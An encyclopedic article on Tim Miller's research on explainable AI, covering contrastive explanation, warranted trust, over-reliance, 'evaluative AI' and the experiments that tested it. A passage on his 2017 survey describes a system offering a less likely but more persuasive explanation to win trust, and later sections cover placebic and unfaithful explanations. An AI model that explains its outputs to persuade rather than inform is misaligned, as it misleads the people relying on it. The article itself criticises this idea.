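# Tim Miller on explanation as an aid to human oversight, not persuasion

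## Explanation, trust and reliance in Miller's work, 2017–2022

Tim Miller is a professor of artificial intelligence at the University of Queensland in Australia, known for bringing research on how people explain things to one another into explainable AI. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), he argues that most AI explanations justify a recommendation the system has already made, and that people decide better when a system gives them evidence for and against the options they are weighing. He did most of his earlier work at the University of Melbourne, where he co-founded a centre for AI and digital ethics, according to the University of Queensland's *Professor Tim Miller* page. In that work he viewed explanations, and the trust they can produce, more favourably.

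Explainable AI refers to methods for explaining to people how or why an AI system produced an output. Much of the research concerns decision support tools, meaning any system that helps a person decide, whether or not it recommends an answer. People using such a tool may follow an AI output when it is wrong, which is called over-reliance, or depart from one when it is right, which is called under-reliance. Researchers measure each error as a share of the cases in which it could happen.

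Calibrated reliance means relying on a system when it is right and not when it is wrong. Suppose a tool answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. A user follows it in 76 of those 80 cases and in 10 of the 20 where it is wrong. The user has rejected good advice in 4 of 80 cases, an under-reliance of 5%, and accepted bad advice in 10 of 20, an over-reliance of 50%. The overall rate of agreement with the tool would not show this difference.

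### How people explain

Miller's first complaint was that AI researchers were designing explanations to suit themselves. In a talk abstract in the workshop proceedings *Interaction Design for Explainable AI* (2018), he borrowed an image from Alan Cooper's book on badly designed software, which likens programmers making the design decisions to inmates running the asylum. He also described the aim of explainable AI as increasing trust and transparency, a goal he would soon qualify.

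Miller's remedy was a long survey, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), which was published in a journal in 2019. He reviewed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science and identified four findings that he thought most AI researchers did not know.

The most important, in his view, is that explanations are contrastive. People usually want to know why something happened rather than something else, typically what they had expected, and they often leave that alternative unsaid. A contrastive explanation gives the differences between the two. For example, "Because she was hot" answers "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" if the questioner expected her to leave the door shut, but not if the questioner wondered why she didn't turn on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain either choice.

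Miller illustrates the point with an imaginary program that sorts pictures of arthropods, using a deliberately simple table of features:

| Type | Legs | Stinger | Eyes | Compound eyes | Wings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 8 | No | 8 | No | 0 |
| Beetle | 6 | No | 2 | Yes | 2 |
| Bee | 6 | Yes | 5 | Yes | 4 |
| Fly | 6 | No | 5 | Yes | 2 |

A complete answer to "Why is it a fly?" would have to list everything in the bottom row. "Why is it a fly rather than a beetle?" can be answered with the single fact that it has five eyes and a beetle has two. The fly's six legs, two wings and compound eyes don't help answer that question, since a beetle has them too. For someone who had expected a bee, the wings and the missing stinger matter instead, and the eyes do not. Contrast therefore shortens the explanation, and the question shows which part of the system's reasoning the person has not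 understood. In practice, people often ask only "Why?", so the system has to guess the alternative they have in mind.

People also select what goes into an explanation. The full causal history of even a small event is too long to tell, so they pick one or two causes, favouring those that were abnormal or intended. When asked why the space shuttle Challenger exploded, they cite the faulty seals and leave out the oxygen in the atmosphere, although the explosion needed both.

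People also prefer explanations that give causes to those that give probabilities. A student who asks why she got 50% in an exam will not be satisfied to hear that most students got about 50%. People don't always prefer the most likely explanation, either. In slides for a talk, *Explainable AI* (2021), Miller assigns probabilities to a case from the psychological literature in which a patient has gained weight and feels tired and sick. Giving up exercise (80% likely), mononucleosis (50%) and a stomach virus (50%) would together explain the symptoms, while pregnancy (15%) would explain all of them by itself. If the three separate causes are independent, their joint probability is 20%, which is higher than that of pregnancy. Experiments that Miller reviews in the 2017 survey found that people tend to prefer a single cause in cases like this, though less strongly when they are given the base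 rates.

The last of the four findings is that explanation is social, a kind of conversation. Explainers fit what they say to what they think the listener already knows. In one experiment in the survey, people explained why a schoolboy called George had assaulted someone. They chose different causes depending on whether they believed their listener already knew about George or about the fight. Listeners can also reply, and a good explainer has to be ready for that.

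People may find an unlikely explanation more satisfying than a likely one, so designers must choose which to give them. In 2017 Miller was more open to giving the unlikely one than his later work would suggest. He wrote that the primary function of explanation is learning, but he listed persuasion among its other functions. Where the goal is to generate trust, he wrote, persuading people that a decision is correct could in some cases matter more than conveying its true cause, and it might be better to offer a less likely but more convincing explanation "if we want them to act in some positive way". He recognised that this creates a conflict, because the system is meant to build trust while the person wants to understand. He also expected people to notice this and suspect the explanations of bias.

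This is a hedged remark in a long survey rather than a research programme. Elsewhere in the paper, Miller separates explanation from justification. A justification shows why a decision is good but does not necessarily describe how the system reached it. In the passage on persuasion, however, he does not consider wrong decisions, where a convincing explanation does harm.

### Warranted and unwarranted trust

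In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Alon Jacovi, Ana Marasović, Tim Miller and Yoav Goldberg began with the common claim that explainable AI exists to increase users' trust, and objected that hardly anyone who made the claim had defined trust.

On their definition, a person trusts a model to keep a particular "contract", meaning a specific behaviour the person expects, such as making correct predictions or not discriminating by race. The person must believe that the model can keep the contract and accept being vulnerable if it doesn't. If nothing is at stake, there is no trust to measure. A model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it is capable of keeping it, regardless of what anyone believes about the model.

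Trust is warranted when the model's trustworthiness causes it. One could test this by making the model worse and seeing whether people's trust falls. Jacovi and Miller give the example of a polished interface. A well-funded project tends to have both a good interface and a good model, so people who trust a model because of its interface will often come to no harm. But their trust is unwarranted, because it would not fall if someone quietly made the model's predictions worse. Distrust is likewise warranted only when it comes from the model's real inability to keep the contract.

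More trust is therefore not a success in itself. Jacovi and Miller rewrite the aim of explainable AI to include increasing people's distrust of systems that don't deserve their trust. In the earlier example, the user answered 86 of the 100 questions correctly, 76 by following good advice and 10 by rejecting bad advice. If a persuasive explanation convinced the user to follow the tool every time, under-reliance would fall from 5% to zero, and a questionnaire would probably record more trust. But over-reliance would rise from 50% to 100%, and the user's score would fall to 80, the same as the tool's.

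They imagine a model that is right only half the time on a two-way choice, no better than a coin toss, but that does well on some groups of people and badly on others. An explanation that reveals this pattern doesn't make the model more accurate, but it helps the user anticipate which answers to accept. On this view, trusting a model to be correct means having some way to tell its good answers from its bad ones.

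In slides for a later talk, *Explainable AI is Dead! Long Live Explainable AI!*, whose title is nearly the same as the 2023 paper's, Miller used a grid to pair over-reliance with unwarranted trust and under-reliance with unwarranted distrust. The pairing is convenient but inexact, because reliance concerns what people do and warrant concerns why they do it. For example, someone who trusts an excellent model because of its interface may never accept a wrong answer, but their trust is still unwarranted.

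Jacovi and Miller argued that showing people a model's reasoning earns warranted trust only if they understand how the model actually works and find that its reasoning matches what they already consider sound. A layperson can read a small, clear decision tree for an expert task but may not know what sound reasoning about that task looks like. Their account also assumes that people read the explanation.

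### Explanations that people do not use

Miller gave up that assumption, in large part because of experiments by other researchers. Social psychologists had found that people comply more readily with a request when it comes with a justification, even one that conveys no information. In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested whether the same holds for software, or whether its explanations need some content to win trust. In a laboratory study, 30 people used a prototype that gave nutrition recommendations. One group saw no explanations, another saw real ones, and another saw "placebic" ones, which had the form of an explanation but no information. The placebic explanations produced levels of perceived trust similar to the real ones.

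Trust that an empty explanation can produce does not reflect the quality of the system. But the study had only 30 people in three groups, so it could have missed a fair-sized difference between real and placebic explanations, and it measured what people reported feeling, not what advice they took. Not all later results agree with it. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge whether Eurovision songs were winners or losers. Those who received plausible but unfaithful explanations were less inclined to follow the AI than those who received none.

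In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) measured behaviour and used more participants. They suspected that users act on a general impression of how good the AI is instead of weighing each explanation. If so, designers needed to change how much effort users made. They borrowed the idea of cognitive forcing from medicine, where examples include checklists and diagnostic time-outs. Applied to AI, it means designing the system so that people think before they see its answer.

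Their 199 participants, recruited through an online marketplace for small paid tasks, had to identify the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in pictures of meals and replace it with one that was similar in flavour but lower in carbohydrates. They made each choice from about ten items. A simulated AI advised them, and the researchers set it to identify the main source of carbohydrates correctly 75% of the time. Its errors came from failing to recognise that ingredient, so an attentive user could have caught them by checking the AI's list of ingredients against the picture.

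Some participants saw the suggestion and its explanation at once, in one version with a statement of the AI's confidence when it was unsure. Others used one of three cognitive forcing designs: they had to click to see the suggestion, or commit to an answer of their own before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds. A further condition offered no AI help. Each person worked under two conditions. For the choice of which ingredient to remove, the averages were as follows:

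| | No AI | Explanation shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The middle row is alarming because, on the questions the AI got wrong, people working alone found the right ingredient about half the time, while people given an explained recommendation almost never did. Cognitive forcing cut over-reliance from 64% to 48%, but people still did far worse on those questions than they would have without help.

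Cognitive forcing also brought no overall gain. A quarter of the questions carried wrong advice, so the averages imply that when the AI was right, people who saw the explanation at once chose correctly about 72% of the time, against about 67% with cognitive forcing. This is a rough calculation, not a statistical test, but it suggests that some of the over-reliance had turned into under-reliance. On the full task, with the replacement included, over-reliance fell from 30% to 26%, a drop too small to distinguish from chance. People found the forcing designs more complex, and when the AI was wrong they did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. The benefit also went mainly to participants who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait Buçinca and colleagues measured with a short questionnaire.

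Miller cites this experiment, together with a later one by Gajos and Mamykina, as showing that explanations did not reduce over-reliance and in some cases increased it. The 2021 experiment does not support this claim, because no group saw recommendations without explanations, so the effect of the explanations cannot be measured. It does show that people who were given an explanation followed wrong advice most of the time.

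Miller had seen something similar in his own research. He reports that when expert board-game players had an AI assistant advising them, many did not really engage with its recommendations. Adding explanations did not help, because the players mostly ignored those too. When they did pay attention, their behaviour changed a little, but their decisions did not improve by a statistically significant amount. Miller describes the study in a few sentences and gives no figures, so his account carries less weight than the controlled experiments, and he acknowledges that explanations did help in some other studies. The experts disregarded advice, while the people choosing ingredients accepted it uncritically, but Miller attributed both failures to people not engaging with the reasons offered.

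## The 2023 case against recommending and then justifying

In his 2023 paper "Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!", Miller blamed the practice of having a system answer first and give its reasons afterwards, rather than explanations that were unclear or easy to ignore. He argued that this practice takes control away from the person deciding and doesn't fit the way people make decisions.

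### Bluster and Prudence

The paper opens with two hypothetical friends who have both shown excellent judgement. Bluster always tells you what the right decision is, even when unsure, and then explains why. Prudence hardly ever offers an opinion, but asks what you are proposing and gives you evidence for and against it and any alternative you raise. When Miller asked over 100 people at a talk which friend they preferred, three chose Bluster.

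That vote is weak evidence for a design, because the description makes Bluster sound overconfident and nobody in the audience had to do the extra work that Prudence demands. Miller doesn't expect people who use a tool like Prudence to like it as much. He predicts that experiments will show them choosing less work and getting worse results, much as Buçinca and colleagues found that people did best with the designs they liked least.

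Miller calls Bluster's approach recommendation-driven support, in which the system proposes an answer and may then justify it. His alternative is hypothesis-driven support, or evaluative AI, in which the person chooses which options to examine and the system gives evidence for and against each, usually without recommending one. Koon (2025) took up the distinction in *A Beautiful Mind* and called the older approach "recommend and defend".

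The criticism extends to contrastive explanation, which Miller had advocated since 2017. He now describes it as a way of persuading people to accept a recommendation, because it gives only evidence for the system's answer and against the alternatives. For example, when asked why a creature is a fly rather than a beetle, the imaginary program that sorts arthropods answers that the creature has five eyes. If the program has miscounted and the creature is a beetle, that answer includes no evidence for the beetle. The program also doesn't help someone deciding between a beetle and a bee, because it compares each alternative only with the fly.

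Miller kept contrast in his proposal. People could still ask what favours one option over another, but they could choose any two options and would get the evidence on both sides.

### How people reach a judgement

When something surprises people, they think of possible causes, look for evidence for and against each one, and settle on the one that fits best, at least until new evidence turns up. The American philosopher Charles Peirce called this abductive reasoning. *Psychology and AI at a Crossroads* (Hoffman, Miller and Clancey, 2022) had already used this idea to describe how people try to work out why an AI system produced an output.

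In the 2023 paper, Miller points out that someone using a decision support tool has two judgements to make. A doctor has to work out which disease caused a patient's symptoms and, if the tool announces a diagnosis, why it produced that diagnosis and whether its reasoning is sound. Ordinary explanations help with the second judgement, so the doctor ends up investigating the software when the question was about the patient. Miller wants tools to support the first judgement directly. Such a tool would treat diseases as hypotheses that might explain the symptoms and supply evidence for or against each one.

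Miller used the psychologist Gary Klein's *Data-Frame Theory* to explain how experts do this. A frame is an explanation, such as a suspected diagnosis, that accounts for the data so far and guides the search for more. People adjust the frame to fit the data they find. As Miller reads this research, experts use intuition to narrow the field to a few likely options, then examine them one by one. Good experts look for evidence against an option as well as for it.

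His main example is a study of trainee anaesthetists handling simulated emergencies. By Miller's account, those who fixed on their first diagnosis did badly, and those who kept an open mind about every option did not do much better. The trainees who made the best decisions jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. Rudolph (2003) reports the study in the dissertation *Into the big muddy and out again*, and calls the opposite of fixation "diagnostic vagabonding", in which a doctor moves from one diagnosis to the next without testing or treating any of them thoroughly.

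This gives some support to a tool that helps doctors test their favourite idea. But Rudolph traced the failures to poor reflection and communication rather than gaps in technical knowledge, and her remedy was a training programme. Her trainees were also short of time, whereas Miller recommends evaluative AI for people who have time to explore their options.

Miller's reliance on experts' first ideas set him against some of his colleagues. Psychologists often distinguish fast, intuitive thinking from slow, deliberate thinking, and several researchers had blamed the fast kind for people's failure to read explanations. Cognitive forcing addresses this by making people slow down. Miller argues that overriding intuition would waste expertise. He cites a study of diagnosis in gastroenterology in which intuition clearly outperformed deliberately testing hypotheses. That result is a little awkward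 for him, because his own tool would encourage people to test hypotheses, but he replies that experts use intuition to generate options and both kinds of thinking to assess them.

He adds that many well-known biases appear when people read a description and give a single answer, but are less common when people can practise and get feedback. He also notes that the experiments in which people ignored explanations recruited members of the public, who had little at stake. This caution also applies to Miller's own argument, because he relies on some of the same experiments to show that recommending and explaining doesn't work.

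### Six criteria

Miller compared his proposal with the alternatives using six criteria for good decision support. He adapted five from a list by the decision researchers Frank Yates and Georges Potworowski, and added a sixth, that people should be able to understand the tool. He then scored five approaches on all six. One was the interpretable model, which combines a small number of features simply enough for a person to follow it directly.

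| Does it help people to... | Recommendation alone | Recommendation with explanation | Interpretable model | Cognitive forcing | Evaluative AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| find options and narrow them down | No | No | No | Partly | Yes |
| identify possible outcomes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| judge which outcomes are likely | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| see who would benefit or suffer (value) | No | No | No | No | No |
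| weigh trade-offs between options | No | Partly | No | Partly | Yes |
| understand how the tool works and when it fails | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

"Partly" usually means that people get help only with the recommended option. Miller gives cognitive forcing some credit for making people think of options themselves, but he still sees it as Bluster, pausing before giving an opinion.

Miller chose the criteria and assigned these ratings himself, without measuring anything. The ratings also reflect what a design offers, whether or not anyone uses it, so explanations get full marks for understanding even though he complains that people often don't engage with them. Evaluative AI fails on value, like everything else in the table, because the person has to work out unaided how much each outcome would matter to those it affects.

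### The skin-lesion example

Miller illustrates the idea with a prototype screen for diagnosing skin lesions, based on a 2018 image-recognition challenge with seven possible diagnoses. The doctor has a magnified photograph of the lesion, its location on the patient's back, and a note that it itches, bleeds and has changed colour. The tool highlights three diagnoses as likely, without recommending one over the others: melanoma, basal cell carcinoma (a common and usually less dangerous skin cancer) and actinic keratosis (a rough patch caused by sun damage).

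Suppose the doctor suspects basal cell carcinoma and selects it. The tool lists the lesion's location, colour, scarring and bleeding as evidence for that diagnosis, and its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour as evidence against. A system that had recommended basal cell carcinoma would typically have shown only the evidence for it. Asymmetry and changing colour are familiar warning signs of melanoma, so the doctor might select melanoma next and compare the two. The doctor makes the final decision, and may have information about the patient that the tool lacks. Miller admits that a real system would be unlikely to shortlist these three diagnoses together, and says he chose them to make the example clear.

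Miller suggests other features for a tool. People could change the inputs and ask for a new assessment. They could name the evidence that supports their view, and the tool would point out the evidence against it. They could record which alternatives they rejected and why, so that someone could reopen the decision later. In another version, the tool gives no output until the person has chosen. If its assessment differs strongly enough from theirs, it then prompts them to consider the answers it rates most likely. This is hard to tell apart from a delayed recommendation, which Miller had criticised in cognitive forcing.

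Miller recommends evaluative AI for medium- and high-stakes decisions that come up infrequently, where a person is accountable for the outcome and has time to explore. Recommendations may still be best when an organisation makes decisions in bulk, and Bluster can be useful when little is at stake or time is short. Even where evaluative AI is suitable, Miller expects it to take more mental effort. He also concedes that people who dismiss recommendations and explanations might dismiss evidence too, which he calls "a very real risk". He responds that people would have more control and would be following a process that comes naturally to them. This was a prediction in 2023, and researchers began to test it in 2024.

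### What user control leaves open

A tool that gives no recommendation can still steer its user. Its designers decide how unlikely an option must be before the tool stops highlighting it, and the model determines which features count for or against each option. Miller suggests highlighting every option whose probability is close enough to the highest, perhaps without showing the probabilities.

Suppose a model gives basal cell carcinoma a probability of 60%, actinic keratosis 25% and melanoma 8%, and the designers highlight any diagnosis within 40 percentage points of the most likely one. Melanoma would not be highlighted, even though an 8% chance of it deserves a doctor's attention because a missed melanoma can kill. A filter based on probability alone ignores how serious each diagnosis is, so evaluative AI's failure to meet the value criterion affects which options people see.

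Letting users choose which diagnoses to examine solves only part of the problem. In Miller's prototype, the other diagnoses stay on the screen, so a doctor who thinks of melanoma can ask about it. A doctor who doesn't think of it gets no prompt, and a beginner is more likely to overlook it than the experts Miller has in mind. If the model has misread the photograph, its evidence may be wrong for every diagnosis the doctor selects. A hurried user could also click through the options, see which has the most evidence listed in its favour, and treat that as the recommendation.

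Miller argues that over-reliance should fall because evaluative AI gives no recommendation to follow. This is partly true by definition, since nobody can accept a wrong answer that the tool never gave. But people can still accept wrong evidence from it, and that trust may be just as unwarranted. Evaluative AI directs their attention to the question they are deciding, but they still have to judge how far to trust the tool.

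### Explanations that people can check

In slides for a January 2024 seminar, Miller summarized his position as "Decision support = verification". On this view, a good tool helps people check a hypothesis by finding evidence that supports or refutes it. Other researchers had also come to see checking as the key, but did not think a system had to withhold its answer.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treated over-reliance as a choice in which people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they stand to gain by getting it right. If checking the explanation takes about as much effort as doing the task, many will accept the answer without checking. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggested that most earlier experiments had this problem, including the one in which people judged pictures of meals.

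They tested the idea in five online experiments with 731 people. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI, usually set to be right 80% of the time, suggested an exit, and some participants also saw its path highlighted. Whenever the AI was wrong, the highlighted path ran through a wall. Highlighting the path made no detectable difference to over-reliance on easy (10 by 10) and medium (25 by 25) mazes, but reduced it on hard ones (50 by 50), where finding the way out unaided took far more effort.

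Participants who got the path as written directions ("left, up, right") over-relied more than those who saw it highlighted, and no less than those who got no explanation. When the researchers coloured the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall, over-reliance fell to zero, though only 15 people saw that version. People also over-relied less when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent.

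These results are evidence against any general claim that people won't engage with a recommendation and its explanation. People will engage if checking is easy enough and the answer matters enough to them. But the mazes were an unusually favourable case, because the researchers wrote the explanations so that every mistake was visible, and anyone can recognise a path that goes through a wall. Vasconcelos and colleagues say they don't know whether the results would hold in high-stakes work or for decisions with no certain answer.

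Fok and Weld (2023) generalized this point in *In Search of Verifiability*, arguing that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer. Most explanations instead describe how the model reached its answer. For example, a model may call a film review positive because it contains several glowing phrases. A reader who sees only those phrases highlighted may agree, even though the reviewer ends by calling the film terrible. By contrast, a sentence from a trusted encyclopedia that gives Einstein's birthplace as Ulm is enough to verify that he was born there.

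Fok and Weld compared 29 results from earlier studies to see whether people working with an AI did better than either alone. They did in all five cases where Fok and Weld judged that the explanation let people verify the AI's recommendation. They did in only three of the other 24, and in those three they also did better when the AI gave recommendations with confidence scores and no explanation. However, Fok and Weld sorted the explanations themselves, after the results were known. They also cite older research which found that a group could solve a mathematical puzzle if just one member had the right answer and could demonstrate it to the others.

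One of Fok and Weld's thought experiments comes close to Miller's position. A person has to find which of a maze's three exits has the shortest route, and an AI recommends one exit and draws the path to it. Fok and Weld conjecture that this won't help much, because the person can't tell whether the other exits are nearer. Showing the shortest path to each exit would help. So people choosing between options need evidence about the options the AI did not recommend, as Miller says, but the AI doesn't necessarily have to withhold its recommendation. People also still depend on the AI for that evidence. They can compare the lengths of the three paths at a glance, but they can't easily confirm that each is the shortest route to its exit.

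In another example, Fok and Weld imagine a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. If uncertain, the person would be sensible to follow the AI, even on the rare occasion when it turned out to be wrong. Fok and Weld use the example to criticise definitions of over-reliance that depend on how a case turns out. It is also relevant to Miller's proposal, because withholding that AI's answer would probably lead the person to make worse decisions.

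Fok and Weld regard evaluative AI as a kind of cognitive forcing, which improves accuracy but takes extra effort, and suggest that explanations people can verify would reduce that effort. Miller distinguishes the two because evaluative AI lets people explore any option, while cognitive forcing only delays the machine's recommendation. But his formula has the same difficulty that Fok and Weld identify for explanations. They list medicine among the fields where explanations usually don't allow verification. In the skin-lesion example, a doctor can check that the lesion is asymmetric, but no list of features proves that it is a basal cell carcinoma. The doctor needs a biopsy to confirm that, and the tool can at most help decide whether to order one.

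## Experiments on evidence without recommendations, 2024–2025

To test evaluative AI, researchers needed a way to calculate how strongly each feature of a case counts for or against each option. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) used a measure called the weight of evidence. The idea goes back to Charles Peirce, and the statistician I. J. Good popularised it in the twentieth century. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) adapted it to explain the outputs of machine-learning models.

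### Weight of evidence

The weight of evidence is the logarithm of how much likelier an observation is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. For a hypothesis h and an observed feature x:

woe(h | x) = log [ P(x | h) / P(x | not h) ]

P(x | h) is the probability of observing x if h is true. A positive weight supports the hypothesis, a negative weight counts against it, and a weight of zero makes no difference. For example, if patients are twice as likely to have a fever with flu as without it, the weight of a fever in favour of flu is log 2, or about 0.69 in natural logarithms. A tool can add the weights of all the features to get a total for each hypothesis.

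Suppose a house's price is low, medium or high, and all three are equally likely at first. The house is in a good location, as are 60% of high-priced houses and 20% of the rest. That gives a weight of log(0.6/0.2), or +1.10, in favour of a high price. The house is also old, as are 10% of high-priced houses and 40% of the rest, which gives a weight of log(0.1/0.4), or −1.39. The total is −0.29, which multiplies the initial 1 to 2 odds of a high price by 0.75, so the probability falls from 33% to 27%. The probability changes little, but the two weights show that there was strong evidence both for and against a high price.

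Adding the weights assumes that the features are independent, both among high-priced houses and among the rest. Real features often overlap: if newer houses tend to be better built, adding separate weights for age and construction quality partly counts the same evidence twice. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues give an exact version of the sum, in which each weight takes account of the features already counted. Le and colleagues used a simpler model that assumes independence, so the evidence it displays can be misleading even when every feature is recorded correctly.

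The weights also leave out how common each option was to begin with. If a symptom is ten times as likely with a disease as without it, but only one patient in 1,000 has the disease, a patient with the symptom has only about a 1% chance of having the disease. Some of the ten machine-learning practitioners whom Alvarez-Melis and colleagues interviewed struggled with these starting probabilities. Le and colleagues avoided the problem by balancing their data so that the three price ranges were equally common, but a clinic cannot make diseases equally common among its patients.

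### The house-price experiment

Le and colleagues recruited 302 members of the public online and showed each one descriptions of 12 houses from Ames, Iowa, with six features such as age, location and construction quality. For each house, participants divided 100 points among low, medium and high prices according to how likely they thought each was. The AI's prediction was wrong for six of the houses, but participants did not know how often it would be wrong.

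The recommendation-driven group saw the AI's prediction and the weight of each feature for or against it. The hypothesis-driven group did not see the prediction, but could choose any of the three prices from a menu and see the weights for it. An explanation-only group saw the weights for the AI's prediction but was not told which price they were for. Gajos and Mamykina had earlier tested a similar design as a form of cognitive forcing.

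| | Recommendation-driven | Explanation only | Hypothesis-driven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
| Over-reliance | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Under-reliance | 17.8% | 41.2% | 24.4% |
| Average time for the task | 17.9 min | 18.6 min | 18.1 min |

The Brier score penalises people for being confident and wrong. Someone who gives their chosen price a likelihood of 80% scores 0.04 if it is right (0.2 squared) and 0.64 if it is wrong (0.8 squared), and their score is the average over all the questions. The hypothesis-driven group did significantly better than both other groups, but the improvement was small, and all three groups averaged worse than the 0.25 that anyone would score by giving their preferred answer 50% every time. The score also combines accuracy with confidence, so a better score does not necessarily mean more correct answers.

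The difference in over-reliance was much larger, at about 21 percentage points. The explanation-only group did equally well on this measure, which suggests that hiding the prediction was enough to stop many people from following it when it was wrong. But that group gave a different answer from the AI in 41% of the cases where the AI was right. People who could see the evidence for all three prices did so in only 24%, so the fuller evidence seems to have helped them reach the correct answer in those cases.

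Over-reliance means something slightly different for the two groups that saw no prediction, because they could agree with the AI by coincidence. Someone guessing at random among three prices would match a wrong prediction a third of the time. No group worked without the AI, so the experiment can't show how many of the shared mistakes people would have made anyway. The hypothesis-driven group could also work out much of the information it wasn't shown. Le and colleagues note that when all the options start out equally likely, the one with the greatest total weight is the model's prediction.

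This experiment did not support Miller's predictions that evaluative AI would take more effort and be less popular. The groups took about the same time, and those who used the hypothesis-driven and recommendation-driven designs gave similar ratings for difficulty, trust and willingness to use the tool. They also felt about equally in control, although giving people more control was one of Miller's main reasons for proposing evaluative AI. However, each participant saw only one design, so none could compare them.

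### Deceptive evidence

In a second experiment, Le and colleagues gave the same questions to 95 new participants and asked them to explain each answer. On ten of the 12 questions, the hypothesis-driven group cited the tool's evidence more often than the other groups. The explanation-only group often relied on their own ideas about houses because they couldn't tell which price the evidence supported.

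Some people in the hypothesis-driven group also noticed when the model was unsure. For one house, a low price and a medium price had similar amounts of evidence for and against them. One participant wrote that either could be right, and another chose medium because the house's age counted strongly against a low price. A single recommendation with its explanation would have hidden how close the two options were.

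On another question, every feature supported a medium price and there was strong evidence against a high one, but the correct answer was high. Le and colleagues report that all the participants chose medium, and call this problem "deceptive evidence". The participants had received no recommendation and had looked at the evidence, as Miller hoped people would, but it led them to the wrong answer.

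Seeing several options can alert people when the model's confidence is low, but when the model is wrong with high confidence, comparing the options can make the mistake look better supported. The instructions warned participants that the tool's evidence could be wrong and that they might sometimes want to use their own intuition, but gave them no way to tell when.

### Why the AI's error rate matters

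Le and colleagues used an AI that was wrong half the time, which favours any design that makes people less likely to follow the AI. Compared with recommendations, the hypothesis-driven design prevented 20.6 cases of over-reliance for every 100 wrong predictions, but added 6.6 cases of under-reliance for every 100 right ones. With half the predictions wrong, that means about seven fewer reliance errors per 100 decisions. If the AI were wrong only 10% of the time, the same rates would produce about four more.

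The two effects cancel out when the AI is wrong in about 24% of cases (6.6 divided by 27.2, the sum of the two differences). With a lower error rate, recommendations would do better. This is a rough calculation from the published averages, not a finding of the experiment. It assumes that the rates would stay the same with a more accurate AI and that both kinds of error are equally harmful, which is often not true in medicine.

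People who reject a wrong answer can also miss the right one, since there are three to choose from. If people who avoided the AI's mistake picked the correct price only half the time, the break-even point would rise to about 39%. It is uncertain how far this correction applies, because Le and colleagues describe over-reliance as giving the same answer as the AI when it is wrong, but their formula, read literally, counts any wrong answer given when the AI is wrong.

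In *Beyond Recommender*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024) directly tested the effect of the AI's error rate. They asked 140 people to sort short news items into business, entertainment or politics, a task that people in a pilot study got right about 80% of the time. Participants answered alone, then again with the AI's help. Some got a recommendation with an explanation. Others got an "Analyzer", which showed the words that counted for and against each category and highlighted two likely categories without choosing between them. The AI was 90% accurate for some participants and 65% for others, and the researchers told them which.

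With the 90% AI, people who received recommendations were significantly more accurate than those who used the Analyzer. With the 65% AI, the Analyzer reduced over-reliance, which Ma and colleagues measured as wrong final answers when the AI was wrong, but its lead in overall accuracy was not statistically significant. These results fit the pattern of the break-even calculation but can't confirm the figure of 24%. Each of the six groups also had just over 20 people, which is a small sample. The 90% AI was better at the task than the participants, so withholding its answer deprived them of useful advice, much as in Fok and Weld's thought experiment about a nearly perfect AI.

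### A test that found no improvement

Kornowicz's *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) included a group working without AI, which Le and colleagues' study lacked. The 375 participants, all in Germany, read 20 facts, such as age, education and smoking status, about each of four real people. They then estimated the probability that each person's income was above the national median. To raise the stakes, Kornowicz paid larger bonuses for more accurate estimates, up to £6.

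The AI classified 15 of the 20 people in the pool correctly. Its evidence came from SHAP, a method that estimates how much each feature raised or lowered the model's output. Participants saw this evidence as bar charts, with a written summary added because people in a pretest had not understood the charts well. In the evaluative AI group, participants had to click one button to see the evidence for a high income and another to see the evidence against it.

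| Group | People | Brier score (lower is better) | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 77 | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence only | 64 | 0.185 | 56 |
| No AI | 62 | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 81 | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evaluative AI | 91 | 0.230 | 52 |

The evaluative AI group had the worst average, but the differences between the five groups were not statistically significant (p = 0.154). Each person made only four estimates, so individual scores varied widely and a modest difference could easily have gone undetected. The result therefore doesn't show that evaluative AI made people's estimates worse, or that the designs were equally good.

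Only 57 of the 91 people in the evaluative AI group opened all the evidence in every round. Those who looked at the two lists usually opened them within a few seconds of each other, which doesn't look like forming a hypothesis and then testing it. When asked how they had made their decisions, 92% of the people without AI mentioned at least one of the facts about the person, compared with 55% in the evaluative AI group. Kornowicz takes this as a sign that participants had handed some of the thinking to the AI, though they may have mentioned the facts less because they also had the AI to write about.

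Several differences in design could explain why Kornowicz's results differed from those of Le and colleagues. Le and colleagues' participants saw evidence for one price as soon as the question appeared and used a menu to see the rest. Kornowicz's participants had to ask for any evidence, and many did not always do so. When people saw the same evidence without having to ask, their average was 0.185, better than the 0.201 of those who also got a recommendation. The difference is in the same direction as in the house-price experiment, but again it could be due to chance.

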